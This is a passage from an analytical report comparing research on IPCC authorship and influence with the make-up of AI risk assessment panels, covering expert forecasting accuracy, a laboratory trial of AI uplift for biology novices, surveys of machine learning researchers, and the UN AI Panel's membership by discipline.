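The sixth of those meetings, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, also ended without a budget. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reported that authors had warned about both problems in an open letter. Governments met again online and agreed a budget for 2027 on 4 December. They put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said that publishing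 everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the failure to agree has already given the governments that wanted a later date what they wanted. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called the IPCC's upbeat press release "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

None of this has changed who the authors are or what they may write in their chapters. But a few governments have been able to delay the work of 664 people without challenging any finding. The Group of 77 also wanted a plenary for the UN Panel. If that plenary had worked by consensus, as the IPCC's does, any large AI power could have delayed the panel's annual report in the same way.

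## What studies of IPCC authorship found, and what carries over to AI

The IPCC publishes its authors' names, countries and institutions, and every reference in its reports, so researchers can check who is selected under its rules. The first studies mostly counted countries. Later studies looked at where the authors had trained, whom they wrote papers with and whose opinions influenced their chapter team, and found divisions that the country counts did not show.

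### Counting countries

Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar (2011), in *Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why*, counted IPCC authors by country across the first four assessments (1990 to 2007). Europe and North America supplied about three-quarters of the 4,394 authors. Forty-five percent of countries, all of them developing, had never had an author.

They then used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to see what predicted a country's number of authors. According to Kandlikar and Zerriffi's summary, income per person, population, university education and use of English all predicted it. Participation from English-speaking developing countries was 2.5 times that from other developing countries. African countries had more authors than the model predicted, Asian and South American countries had fewer, and the small island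 nations of Oceania did worst.

Income and education may matter only because rich countries have more climate scientists. If so, the IPCC was drawing fairly from an unequal pool. The effect of English is harder to explain that way, because knowing English makes scientists easier for selectors to find and helps them publish in the journals selectors read, but doesn't make them better scientists.

Part of the gap arose before the IPCC selected anyone. In *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, Hannah Hughes (2024) describes an IPCC survey of governments about their nominations for the fourth assessment. Of the 22 developing countries and economies in transition that replied, half had nominated nobody, while more than 90% of the developed countries that replied had nominated someone. Only 38 governments replied, and Hughes suspects that the others nominated even fewer people.

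Hughes, a political scientist at Aberystwyth University, also cites a finding by Ho-Lem and colleagues that 90% of contributing authors in the first four assessments came from developed countries. Lead authors could recruit whomever they liked for this role, and they mostly asked colleagues and people in their own academic networks.

By 2025, half of the seventh assessment's authors were citizens of Global South countries, according to Tandon's analysis for Carbon Brief, but only 42% (280 people) worked there. The figures differ because the IPCC lists each author's country of citizenship and the country of their institution, so a Kenyan at a British university counts towards the South by citizenship and the North by workplace. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 were citizens of other countries.

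People also move in the other direction. Thirteen authors work at institutions in Saudi Arabia, but only five are Saudi citizens. Other moves, such as those of Indian citizens who work in Nepal or Malaysia, don't change the totals. The gap of eight percentage points, or about 50 people, is therefore a net figure, and more authors than that have probably crossed between North and South.

Scientists told Carbon Brief that experts from the South often find it easier to apply through a Northern institution. A panel can therefore raise its count of Southern citizens without recruiting anyone from a Southern university. The workplace figure is better for judging progress, because the IPCC didn't publish citizenship for all its earlier reports. The South's 42% share by workplace is a record. But Carbon Brief's definition of the South covers all of Asia except Japan, including some rich countries.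 Africa has around 70 authors and Europe more than 200.

### Where the authors trained

For *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (2016), Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues collected the CVs of the people who wrote the fifth assessment's 2014 volume on limiting climate change and traced where each had studied and worked. Many authors whom the IPCC listed under developing countries had trained in the United States or Britain.

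Matthew Paterson, one of the four researchers, explained the result in *Whose Views?*, a post for CIPS, a research centre at the University of Ottawa. He thought it made the North-South divide much sharper than the counts suggested, because these authors had taken on "forms of knowledge arguably suiting Northern interests". The "arguably" matters, because a Brazilian engineer with a doctorate from Berkeley may have used the methods she learned there on Brazil's problems ever since, and her CV can't show what she concluded.

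In his own, more cautious summary, Corbera wrote that the shortage of Southern-trained authors may reflect a structural problem the IPCC can't address, since the best-known training centres are in the North. He added that the study did not challenge the validity of the report's messages.

The CVs also showed that economists and engineers dominated the volume, while sociologists, human geographers and political scientists were marginal. Andreas Bjurström and Merritt Polk had found a similar pattern when they classified the references in the IPCC's 2001 assessment by discipline for *Physical and economic bias in climate change research* (2011). Natural science dominated the references, and economics dominated the social science. The large share of natural science isn't surprising in a report on the climate, but the dominance of economics is more telling, because sociologists and political scientists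 also study why people and governments use so much energy.

Corbera and colleagues mapped who had written papers with whom. A core of 20 to 30 people, out of about 270, collaborated extensively and regularly. They were mostly from continental Europe and worked on large computer models of future emissions. Of the 20 who co-wrote most with one another, 85% had already worked on at least one assessment and half on three or more.

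### How a small network shapes the field

Hughes and Paterson (2017), in *Narrowing the climate field*, asked how such a group forms and how it affects the research. They studied the same volume, whose writing team they put at 279 people. They added data on earlier IPCC service and on how often the report cited each author, and they surveyed the authors. They picked out 44 people who either had more than 15 papers cited or were among the 20 most central in the co-author network. They measured centrality by betweenness, which is how often the path between two other people in the network runs through a given person.

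Of these 44, 39 were men, 27 were European and 17 were economists. Most (25) had worked on at least two earlier assessments, so veterans evidently remained at the centre even though 73% of all the fifth assessment's authors were new to the IPCC.

The 38 most-cited authors accounted for 53% of the report's citations to work by its own authors. Another 71 had no work cited except earlier IPCC reports. That group included 49% of the Southern authors but only 12% of the Northern ones. Hughes and Paterson suggest that the Southern authors may have published less, or that the report may have overlooked what they published, perhaps because it wasn't in English. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies.

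The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), in Austria, connected much of the core. It employed only five of the 279 authors while they prepared the report, but 99 had either worked there at some point or co-written a paper with someone who had. These 99 included 34 of the 44, and 53% of the people who wrote the summary for policymakers.

These figures are weaker evidence of a problem than they seem. In most fields a minority of researchers write a large share of the papers, and a panel that wants experts will pick many of them. Hughes and Paterson also chose the 44 for being well cited or well connected, so unsurprisingly many had links to a large institute. Modelling the world's energy system takes big teams, so a few institutes would probably be prominent however the IPCC chose its authors.

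The evidence on what authors do after their appointment is more worrying. At the first meeting, in July 2011, the volume's leaders asked chapter teams to look for gaps in the literature and consider how to fill them by October 2013, the deadline for new publications. Authors with IPCC experience and available collaborators were best placed to do this. In the survey, 67% of the core group said they had published work to fill gaps in that assessment, compared with 46% of the other respondents. In the core group, 92% were already working on research for the next assessment. Only 62 people replied to the survey, so the core group's percentages are based on small numbers.

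In the chapter on agriculture and forestry, for example, everyone on the team except the review editors put their name to the same article, which the report then cited. For four of the 17 authors, it was their only paper in the references.

There is a good case for this practice. If nobody has studied a question that governments want answered, it is better for experts to study it than to leave it unanswered, and the paper still has to pass peer review. But this means the same people decide what research is missing, produce it and judge how much weight it deserves.

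Joining the IPCC also seems to change whom scientists work with. Hughes and Paterson compared papers from before and after 2011 by 95 authors with a moderate number of citations (three to ten). These authors were connected to about 50% more co-authors on average in the later period. The timing suggests that the IPCC contributed to the increase, but they had no comparison group of similar scientists who weren't selected, and collaboration may have been growing throughout the field.

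### Being present and being heard

None of these studies observed how much a particular author influenced the text. Hughes's 2024 chapter comes closest, drawing on interviews, IPCC documents and other people's surveys. The IPCC usually appoints two coordinating lead authors to each chapter, one from a developed country and one from a developing country or an economy in transition. They are formally equal, but according to all of Hughes's interviews, the one from the developed country leads.

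She gives several reasons. Less fluent English speakers struggle to follow heated, fast arguments, so they seldom interrupt. Coordinating lead authors from rich countries often get a research assistant, while their counterparts do not. Access to journals has been uneven too. For the fourth assessment, the physical science group arranged free access with several publishers, but for the next one the mitigation group could offer its authors only a database and encouragement to share. Some developing-country authors had to ask colleagues for the papers they were supposed to assess.

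Some authors from rich countries see the problem differently. In a 2010 survey, one coordinating lead author complained of "far too many politically correct appointments" and said that half the lead authors on the chapter were not competent. A lead author from a developing country partly agreed, writing that the team had been welcoming but that the members from developing countries, including the respondent, were out of their "intellectual depth". Hughes thinks such judgements mistake a lack of resources for a lack of ability. That must often be true, but we can't tell from a survey comment which explanation fits a particular person. A lack of resources doesn't explain the experience of an African woman in another survey, who said she was as qualified as the others, confident and fluent in English, but "was never listened to".

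The imbalance was greater among reviewers. From the second to the fifth assessments, experts from developing countries made up 28% of authors but 13% of reviewers. Reviewing is open to anyone with relevant expertise, so a quota for authors doesn't increase the number of reviewers from those countries.

Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) report in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* that some developing-country authors drop out during an assessment because they can't spare the time, but their names stay on the chapter. A diversity figure calculated when the IPCC announces its authors may therefore count people who later contribute very little.

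Researchers who worked on the sixth assessment have made similar complaints in public. The Intercept (2022) reported that Yamina Saheb, an energy economist and dual citizen of Algeria and France, was stunned by how the IPCC treated researchers from the Global South when she started work there in 2019. *Diversity in IPCC author's composition does not equate to inclusion* (Caretta and Maharaj, 2024), a short comment in *Nature Climate Change*, draws on the experience of two researchers who helped write the assessment's volume on impacts.

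Shobha Maharaj then led a longer paper with 20 co-authors, the preprint *Adverse Climate*. It collects first-hand accounts, mainly from the same volume, of barriers facing Southern authors, people of colour, women, early-career scientists, non-native English speakers and people outside academia. *Adverse Climate* criticises the "meritocracy myth", the belief that recognition in science reflects talent alone.

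In the *FAQs* that accompany the preprint, Maharaj gives a diversity figure of 51% for the seventh assessment but warns against complacency. She wants an ombudsperson, fairer access to resources and a transparent process for choosing authors. People who had a bad experience are more likely to join a project like this, so we can't tell from the accounts how common such treatment is. But several of the group, including Maharaj, are writing the next assessment, so it would be hard to dismiss them as hostile outsiders.

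### What the IPCC says it can't fix

In *We're not quite there yet*, a June 2024 interview in African Arguments, the interviewer pointed out to IPCC chair Jim Skea that Africans make up around 16% of the world's population but only 1% of authors in published climate research. Skea replied that it was "beyond the mandate and capacity of the IPCC to steer the world's scientific endeavours", but said the IPCC could address representation in its own work and encourage authors to include a wider range of literature. The IPCC aims for a 50/50 balance between developed and developing countries in author teams and meetings. He also prioritised the quality of participation and preventing a few countries from dominating their regions.

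Skea is right about the main cause. The United States spends more than 2.5% of its GDP on research and development, while no country in sub-Saharan Africa spends more than 1%, according to figures Hughes cites. A panel of volunteers can't change that, but it can decide how to measure merit. IPCC staff have screened nominees by citation counts and by the h-index, a score that rises with the number of well-cited papers. Selecting by these scores reproduces the inequality of world science unless someone adjusts them for region, as the IPCC sometimes does.

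His answer is also incomplete, because the IPCC does steer research to some extent. It asks authors to find gaps in research and encourages them to fill those gaps, and some have planned their publications around its timetable. If the IPCC can prompt a team to write a paper on forestry, it could also encourage its authors to work with scientists in West Africa to fill gaps in research on the region. Somebody else would have to fund this, but it wouldn't require the IPCC to run the world's science.

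### Which lessons apply to AI

The findings about networks are the most likely to carry over, because they don't depend on anything specific to climate. Selectors notice people they have heard of, newcomers gain standing by working with established members, and insiders know what the next report will need. The AI bodies are also small. The UN Panel has 40 members, fewer than the 44 people at the core of one IPCC volume. The two AI bodies already share Bengio and several other people, so they could easily end up drawing on the same network.

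The UN Panel's limit of two members per affiliation is a weak safeguard against this. The same limit on the IPCC's 2014 mitigation volume would have removed three of IIASA's five current employees and left the other 96 people in the institute's network. A better test would be to check candidates' co-authors and past employers. Anyone could do this for the AI bodies, since both publish their members' names and AI researchers usually post their papers online.

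Secretariats deserve the same attention. Hughes and colleagues report that nearly all of the IPCC's technical staff used to be based at the institution of each working group's developed-country co-chair, and that those co-chairs' scientific outlook and networks came to dominate the reports. The IPCC has since tried harder to give developing-country co-chairs support of their own. The Safety Report's secretariat, which advises Bengio on whom to recruit, is partly based at his own institute, Mila. Its staff can only suggest people they know of, though this doesn't show that they favour their friends.

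The second lesson that applies to AI is that quotas change who sits on a panel before they change who has influence on it. A cap on members per nationality gets people from 37 countries onto the UN Panel but doesn't give them assistants, paid time or a good internet connection. The Panel meets mostly online, and when the IPCC's meetings moved online during the Covid pandemic, poor connections shut some authors from developing countries out of the process altogether. Members of the UN Panel may have better connections, but they have less time to catch up on what they miss.

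The IPCC has tried some inexpensive remedies, such as using junior "chapter scientists", who learn the work by helping the authors, and offering training in how to assess literature. The UN could copy these without renegotiating the resolution.

Other lessons depend on conditions that don't hold for AI. The IPCC's authors had more than two years between their first meeting and the deadline for new papers, while the UN Panel's three months of drafting left members little time to fill gaps with their own research. Annual reports could still speed up the cycle in the long run, because AI researchers can post a paper as soon as they finish it and the Panel's members serve for three years. But a yearly report also lets the Safety Report's Chair change the writers each time, whereas the IPCC's teams are fixed for most of an assessment. Frequent reports might therefore entrench a network or break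 it up, depending on whether the people in charge replace writers.

The evidence also differs. The IPCC relies mainly on published research, so Hughes and Paterson could use citations as a rough guide to whose work mattered. In AI, an expert might shape a chapter because she has seen the results of a company's unpublished safety test, and a count of references would not show her influence. Journal access, which the IPCC has struggled to provide, would be a much smaller problem for AI, but library access would not give members a company's internal data.

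The AI bodies also lack a plenary of governments to challenge what a narrow group of authors overlooks. A chapter in the IPCC's second assessment, in 1995, valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. Developing countries objected to the economic assumptions, and the volume stalled in the approval session. Hughes notes that better oversight of how the authors handled reviewers' comments could have prevented the dispute. Without a plenary, the AI bodies depend more heavily on their reviewers and on having someone on the panel who would object to such a number.

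A plenary is only a partial remedy, because only about 40 of the IPCC's 195 member governments take an active part in its decisions. It may also introduce bias. Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that ties between authors and governments of the same nationality can bias a report, and they test this on governments' comments on the latest mitigation summary. This is less of a risk for the UN Panel, because governments don't approve its text.

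The biggest difference from the IPCC may be that the literature on AI is young and divided. Paterson inferred from the 2016 study that the IPCC's mitigation authors could agree only because they came from a narrow range of countries and disciplines. He thought a consensus report would be impossible with more sociologists, political scientists and scholars trained in the global South. The UN Panel's "broad consensus" seems to count against him, although it left members free to disagree on particular points. Ressa's remark about building toward the centre also suggests that a broad panel may reach a consensus by saying less.

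Choosing a narrow group of experts is riskier for AI than for climate. Paterson thought the mitigation volume's narrow authorship affected which policies it favoured but did not undermine the IPCC's general conclusions about whether the climate is changing. Experts on AI disagree about more basic matters, including whether AI could cause a catastrophe. A group drawn from one side of that dispute could determine the main finding as well as the details.

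Hughes and colleagues wrote their study for another proposed panel, on antimicrobial resistance (AMR), in which microbes evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them. Fourteen people who had experience of the IPCC or had studied it took part in interviews and roundtables. The study's main advice is to involve, from the start, the people who will have to act on the findings. Hughes and colleagues point out that governments learn the science by reviewing drafts, and that some developing countries rely on the IPCC because they can't afford a large assessment of their own. Some participants thought governments could approve the outline and review the drafts but let the authors decide the final text.

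That compromise suits antimicrobial resistance better than AI, because governments regulate medicines and farming and run many of the hospitals. A health ministry in Malawi can't change how American and Chinese companies build their models. But it does have to decide whether to buy an AI system for its clinics, and reviewing a draft could teach its staff what to ask the seller. The UN could let governments review drafts without giving them a vote on the text.

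A weakness of much of this evidence is that the best-known research on how a small network came to dominate the IPCC comes largely from a few researchers who work together. Hughes co-wrote the 2016, 2017 and 2025 studies and wrote the 2024 chapter alone, and Paterson worked on two of them. Ho-Lem and colleagues and Carbon Brief independently confirmed the imbalance between countries. Other researchers still need to test the claims about influence inside chapter teams, ideally by tracking whose sentences survive from one draft to the next.

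## Whether machine learning expertise makes for better judgement about AI risk

The case for choosing scientists by technical standing depends on the assumption that people who build or study AI systems judge the risks better than others do. The studies of IPCC authorship traced who had influence, but they didn't test whether those people had good judgement. For AI, researchers have gathered some direct evidence by asking different kinds of experts for predictions and then checking the answers.

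Judging AI risk requires forecasting what models will be able to do, working out whether those abilities would lead to harm, and anticipating how people and institutions would respond. A person can be good at one of these and poor at the others.

### Forecasting what AI can do

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The participants were 80 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats, and 89 "superforecasters", people with proven records of predicting events. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which now have known outcomes. The table gives the probability each group assigned to four results that AI later achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

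| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, giving the results an average probability of 24.6%, against 9.7% for the superforecasters, though they too gave each result less than a 50% chance. Their advantage may have come partly from a general tendency to expect progress. Domain experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about clean energy, and their forecasts there were less accurate as a result. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the domain experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters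 $4.50.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Panels may work differently, because their members debate and agree on a text instead of averaging independent answers. If they work the same way, having a mixture of people matters more than finding the best discipline.

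AI experts also did better than superforecasters in more recent forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

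The writer Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. He found that he had been too cautious himself. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

His scoring is informal, and the result depends on which forecasts one picks. The research group Epoch AI scored a survey about five benchmarks at the end of 2025 and got a more favourable result. The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one.

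It is also unclear how much of the experts' advantage comes from machine learning expertise. Some of Todd's comparisons use the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. Researchers chosen only for their machine learning papers did badly on at least one important question. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 people who had published at top conferences when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

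Company leaders may have done well because they had seen models that nobody outside their companies had seen. That advantage would come from access, which a professor of machine learning doesn't have.

Superforecasters have since caught up with the experts, which suggests that people without technical training can learn from being wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported the same expert panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. Asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters also expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts, in 2047 instead of 2050.

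None of this is strong evidence of who is right about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions with their beliefs about existential risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. In a later exercise, 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI discussed it at length. The worried side, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The organisers had picked people who disagreed, so the gap is wider than it would be between typical members of the two groups, but benchmark scores cannot be used to determine which side is closer to the truth.

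Capability forecasts still matter to a panel because they affect which risks it looks at. Members who don't expect AI to have a particular ability until 2054 are unlikely to assess the dangers of that ability in 2026.

### Judging whether an ability leads to harm

In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. A machine learning researcher could reasonably have inferred from that score that the model would help a novice make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory.

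The study had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, everyone worked without instruction on tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

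Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all the core tasks, which was not a significant difference. The models may have helped with individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74, which would mean they reduced success, to 2.62.

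Language models helped novices far more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that models raised novices' accuracy on the computer tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Anyone who relied on tests of that kind would have expected models to help more in the laboratory than they did.

The laboratory trial's designers needed knowledge from outside machine learning to decide which tasks could represent the whole process, how healthy the cells had to be and how much a beginner could do in eight weeks. After the experiment ended, but before they knew who had used the models, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because of limits on the materials they had provided. Most computer scientists would have to rely on a virologist to judge whether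 that correction was fair.

Even people with this knowledge misjudged how hard the tasks were. The trial's designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A null result from a trial that weak does not rule out a benefit large enough to worry a government.

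Interpreting the results also took laboratory knowledge. In the DNA task, 60 people with models ordered materials and 56 of them seemed to have ordered the right ones, but only 12 produced the right DNA, which suggested that they lacked manual skill. Researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND went through the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, and found that many people had ordered several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

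Bad advice from the models therefore explains at least part of the participants' apparent clumsiness. Those who chose the wrong pieces might still have failed at the bench with the right ones, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, and those who chose correctly may have been more capable in general. But the reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, because the 2026 models they tried no longer made several of the mistakes. Machine learning expertise is useful here for judging why a model gave bad advice and whether the next one will.

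The trial also leaves the question open for later models. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while it was running, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They supplied the laboratory and materials and studied only novices. A model might help a team of trained biologists more, but a trial of that would be much harder to run. In METR's article, one of the people who ran the trial recommends repeating such trials about every six months. The first took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million.

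Biologists disagree about what protects the public. Some people took the trial as evidence that "tacit knowledge", the know-how people gain only through practice, is a barrier to misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio to argue that the term lumps together very different skills. A beginner can learn to handle a pipette in days or weeks, while diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of practice. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. A panel of computer scientists would have trouble judging this argument because it depends on knowledge of laboratory work.

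A survey about the trial gives some reason to doubt that biologists should simply take over. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. The median virologist expected 30% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Superforecasters expected 8% and 16%, which was much closer to the actual results, and the biosecurity experts' predictions fell in between. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the tasks are for beginners.

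The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that virologists forecast worse. It does suggest that knowing how to run an experiment is a separate ability from predicting its result. Parry and colleagues didn't include a group of machine learning researchers, so we don't know how well such a group would have forecast compared with the virologists.

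A panel could divide the work between disciplines by asking conditional questions. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. People who test models can say whether a model has those abilities. Biologists and security specialists can estimate how much the abilities would raise the chance of an epidemic, and forecasters can check whether the resulting numbers make sense.

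### Judging how societies respond

Evidence on this skill is thin. The best-known example is Geoffrey Hinton, one of the Safety Report's senior advisers, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall, reports that Hinton has since admitted his predictions about jobs were wrong. One bad forecast can't support Bolt's much broader claim that AI makes workers more productive without eliminating jobs. But one would expect an expert on models to make this kind of mistake. Reading scans is a task, while the number of jobs for radiologists also depends on things health economists study, such as how many scans doctors order, who is liable for errors and what else radiologists do.

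Todd's comparison contains a similar split. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right, but many of them had badly underestimated what models would be able to do. Their correct forecast doesn't show much insight, because it is usually safe to predict that the economy will carry on as before, and the effects may still come.

Forecasters did worse at predicting how quickly people would buy and use AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. People who judge adoption well may therefore not judge its effects well, or the reverse, so a panel may need different people for each.

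Other social effects are even harder to score. In the 2026 expert panel, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute can't yet say which group is right on either question, and it may never be able to for the overall effect, because people disagree about what counts as positive.

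### Whom the surveys count as experts

Claims about what "AI experts" believe usually come from surveys of people who publish machine learning papers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them replied in October 2023. Defining experts by publication is practical because anyone can check who qualifies, it produces a long list of people to contact, and Grace's team could test whether some groups replied more often than others (mostly they didn't).

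The definition, though, measures the ability to publish machine learning research. Someone with a paper on compressing images qualifies, while a virologist who tests models for dangerous abilities or a safety engineer whose employer keeps her work secret may not. The respondents gave unaided machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the answer to the same question in 2022. Part of that change was surely a sensible response to new models, but it also suggests that the earlier answer had little basis.

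Field (2025) asked a smaller group what they knew about AI safety (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. To qualify, they needed a peer-reviewed paper or a year of professional experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, and only about ten were safety researchers.

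Many respondents didn't know basic ideas in the field. One is instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which doesn't match his results.) Scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than the people in charge of them, was unfamiliar to 58%. A third were unfamiliar even with the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values.

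In the group, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. Field describes two views of AI, as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. People who knew more safety terms tended towards the second. For example, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15% of those who knew the term.

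Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from not having read the research. This may be partly true, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave participants one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, and their opinions barely changed. This result doesn't support his explanation, although a five-minute reading is a weak test.

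Knowing a theory's name doesn't make someone a good judge of whether it is true. The safety researchers knew less than the others about some standard machine learning methods, so both groups had gaps. But the survey does show that a strong publication record in machine learning doesn't guarantee even a passing knowledge of research on AI risk, so a panel that wants such knowledge has to ask for it separately.

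### Scoring forecasts of harm

The best evidence would come from asking machine learning researchers, biologists, economists, sociologists and superforecasters to forecast the same harms, and then scoring their forecasts. They could predict next year's losses from AI-enabled fraud, employment in particular occupations, or the results of the next laboratory trial. The organisers would have to define each outcome in advance and compare each group's forecasts with a simple extrapolation of the current trend, which individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat.

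Parry and colleagues came close to this for a single trial. Adding machine learning researchers next time would be easy, although the groups should be much larger than 17 virologists. If the machine learning researchers were more accurate about both harms and benchmarks, that would considerably strengthen the case for choosing panels by technical standing. If they were more accurate only about benchmarks, it would make more sense to rely on them for what models can do and on other people for the effects.

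Forecasting scores are less helpful for judging forecasts of catastrophes, which are too rare to provide a track record. The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030, and the results may show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk. The UN Panel's current members finish their term in February 2029, so whoever chooses their successors will not have that evidence.

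## Which disciplines and institutions are represented on the panels

The published membership lists of the UN Panel and the Safety Report show how far each combines people who know about AI models with people who know about the models' effects.

### Computer scientists hold most of the UN's 40 seats

The table below puts each member of the UN Panel in one group, based on the short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Most members' current post and training fit the same group. The table marks members as mixed cases if their post and training fit different groups, or if they also have a post in a second field. It groups these members by their training or home discipline, so an economist who now builds language models counts as an economist.

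| Group | Clear cases | Mixed cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and engineering | 28: Abebe Tadesse, Alhanai, Barral, Bengio, Bissyandé, Bravo, Coello Coello, Dieng, El-Assady, Kim, Korhonen, Kumar, Lu, Ludermir, Marivate, Matsuo, Nakatumba Nabende, Nickel, Orji, Ottley, Pirker, Ravindran, Rokach, Sankowski, Savarese, Schölkopf, Song, Wang | 3: Heidari, Korolova, Palmer | 31 |
| Natural sciences and medicine | 1: Demirköz | 3: Dramé, Mateen, Orús | 4 |
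| Social science, humanities, law and journalism | 4: Coeckelbergh, Livingstone, Neznamov, Ressa | 1: Teo | 5 |

People from computing and engineering hold 31 of the 40 seats. Classifying Heidari, Korolova and Palmer outside computing would lower the count to 28, and classifying the other four mixed cases as computing would raise it to 35. The biographies often leave out what a person studied, so full CVs might change the classification of one or two more people, but computing would still have a large majority.

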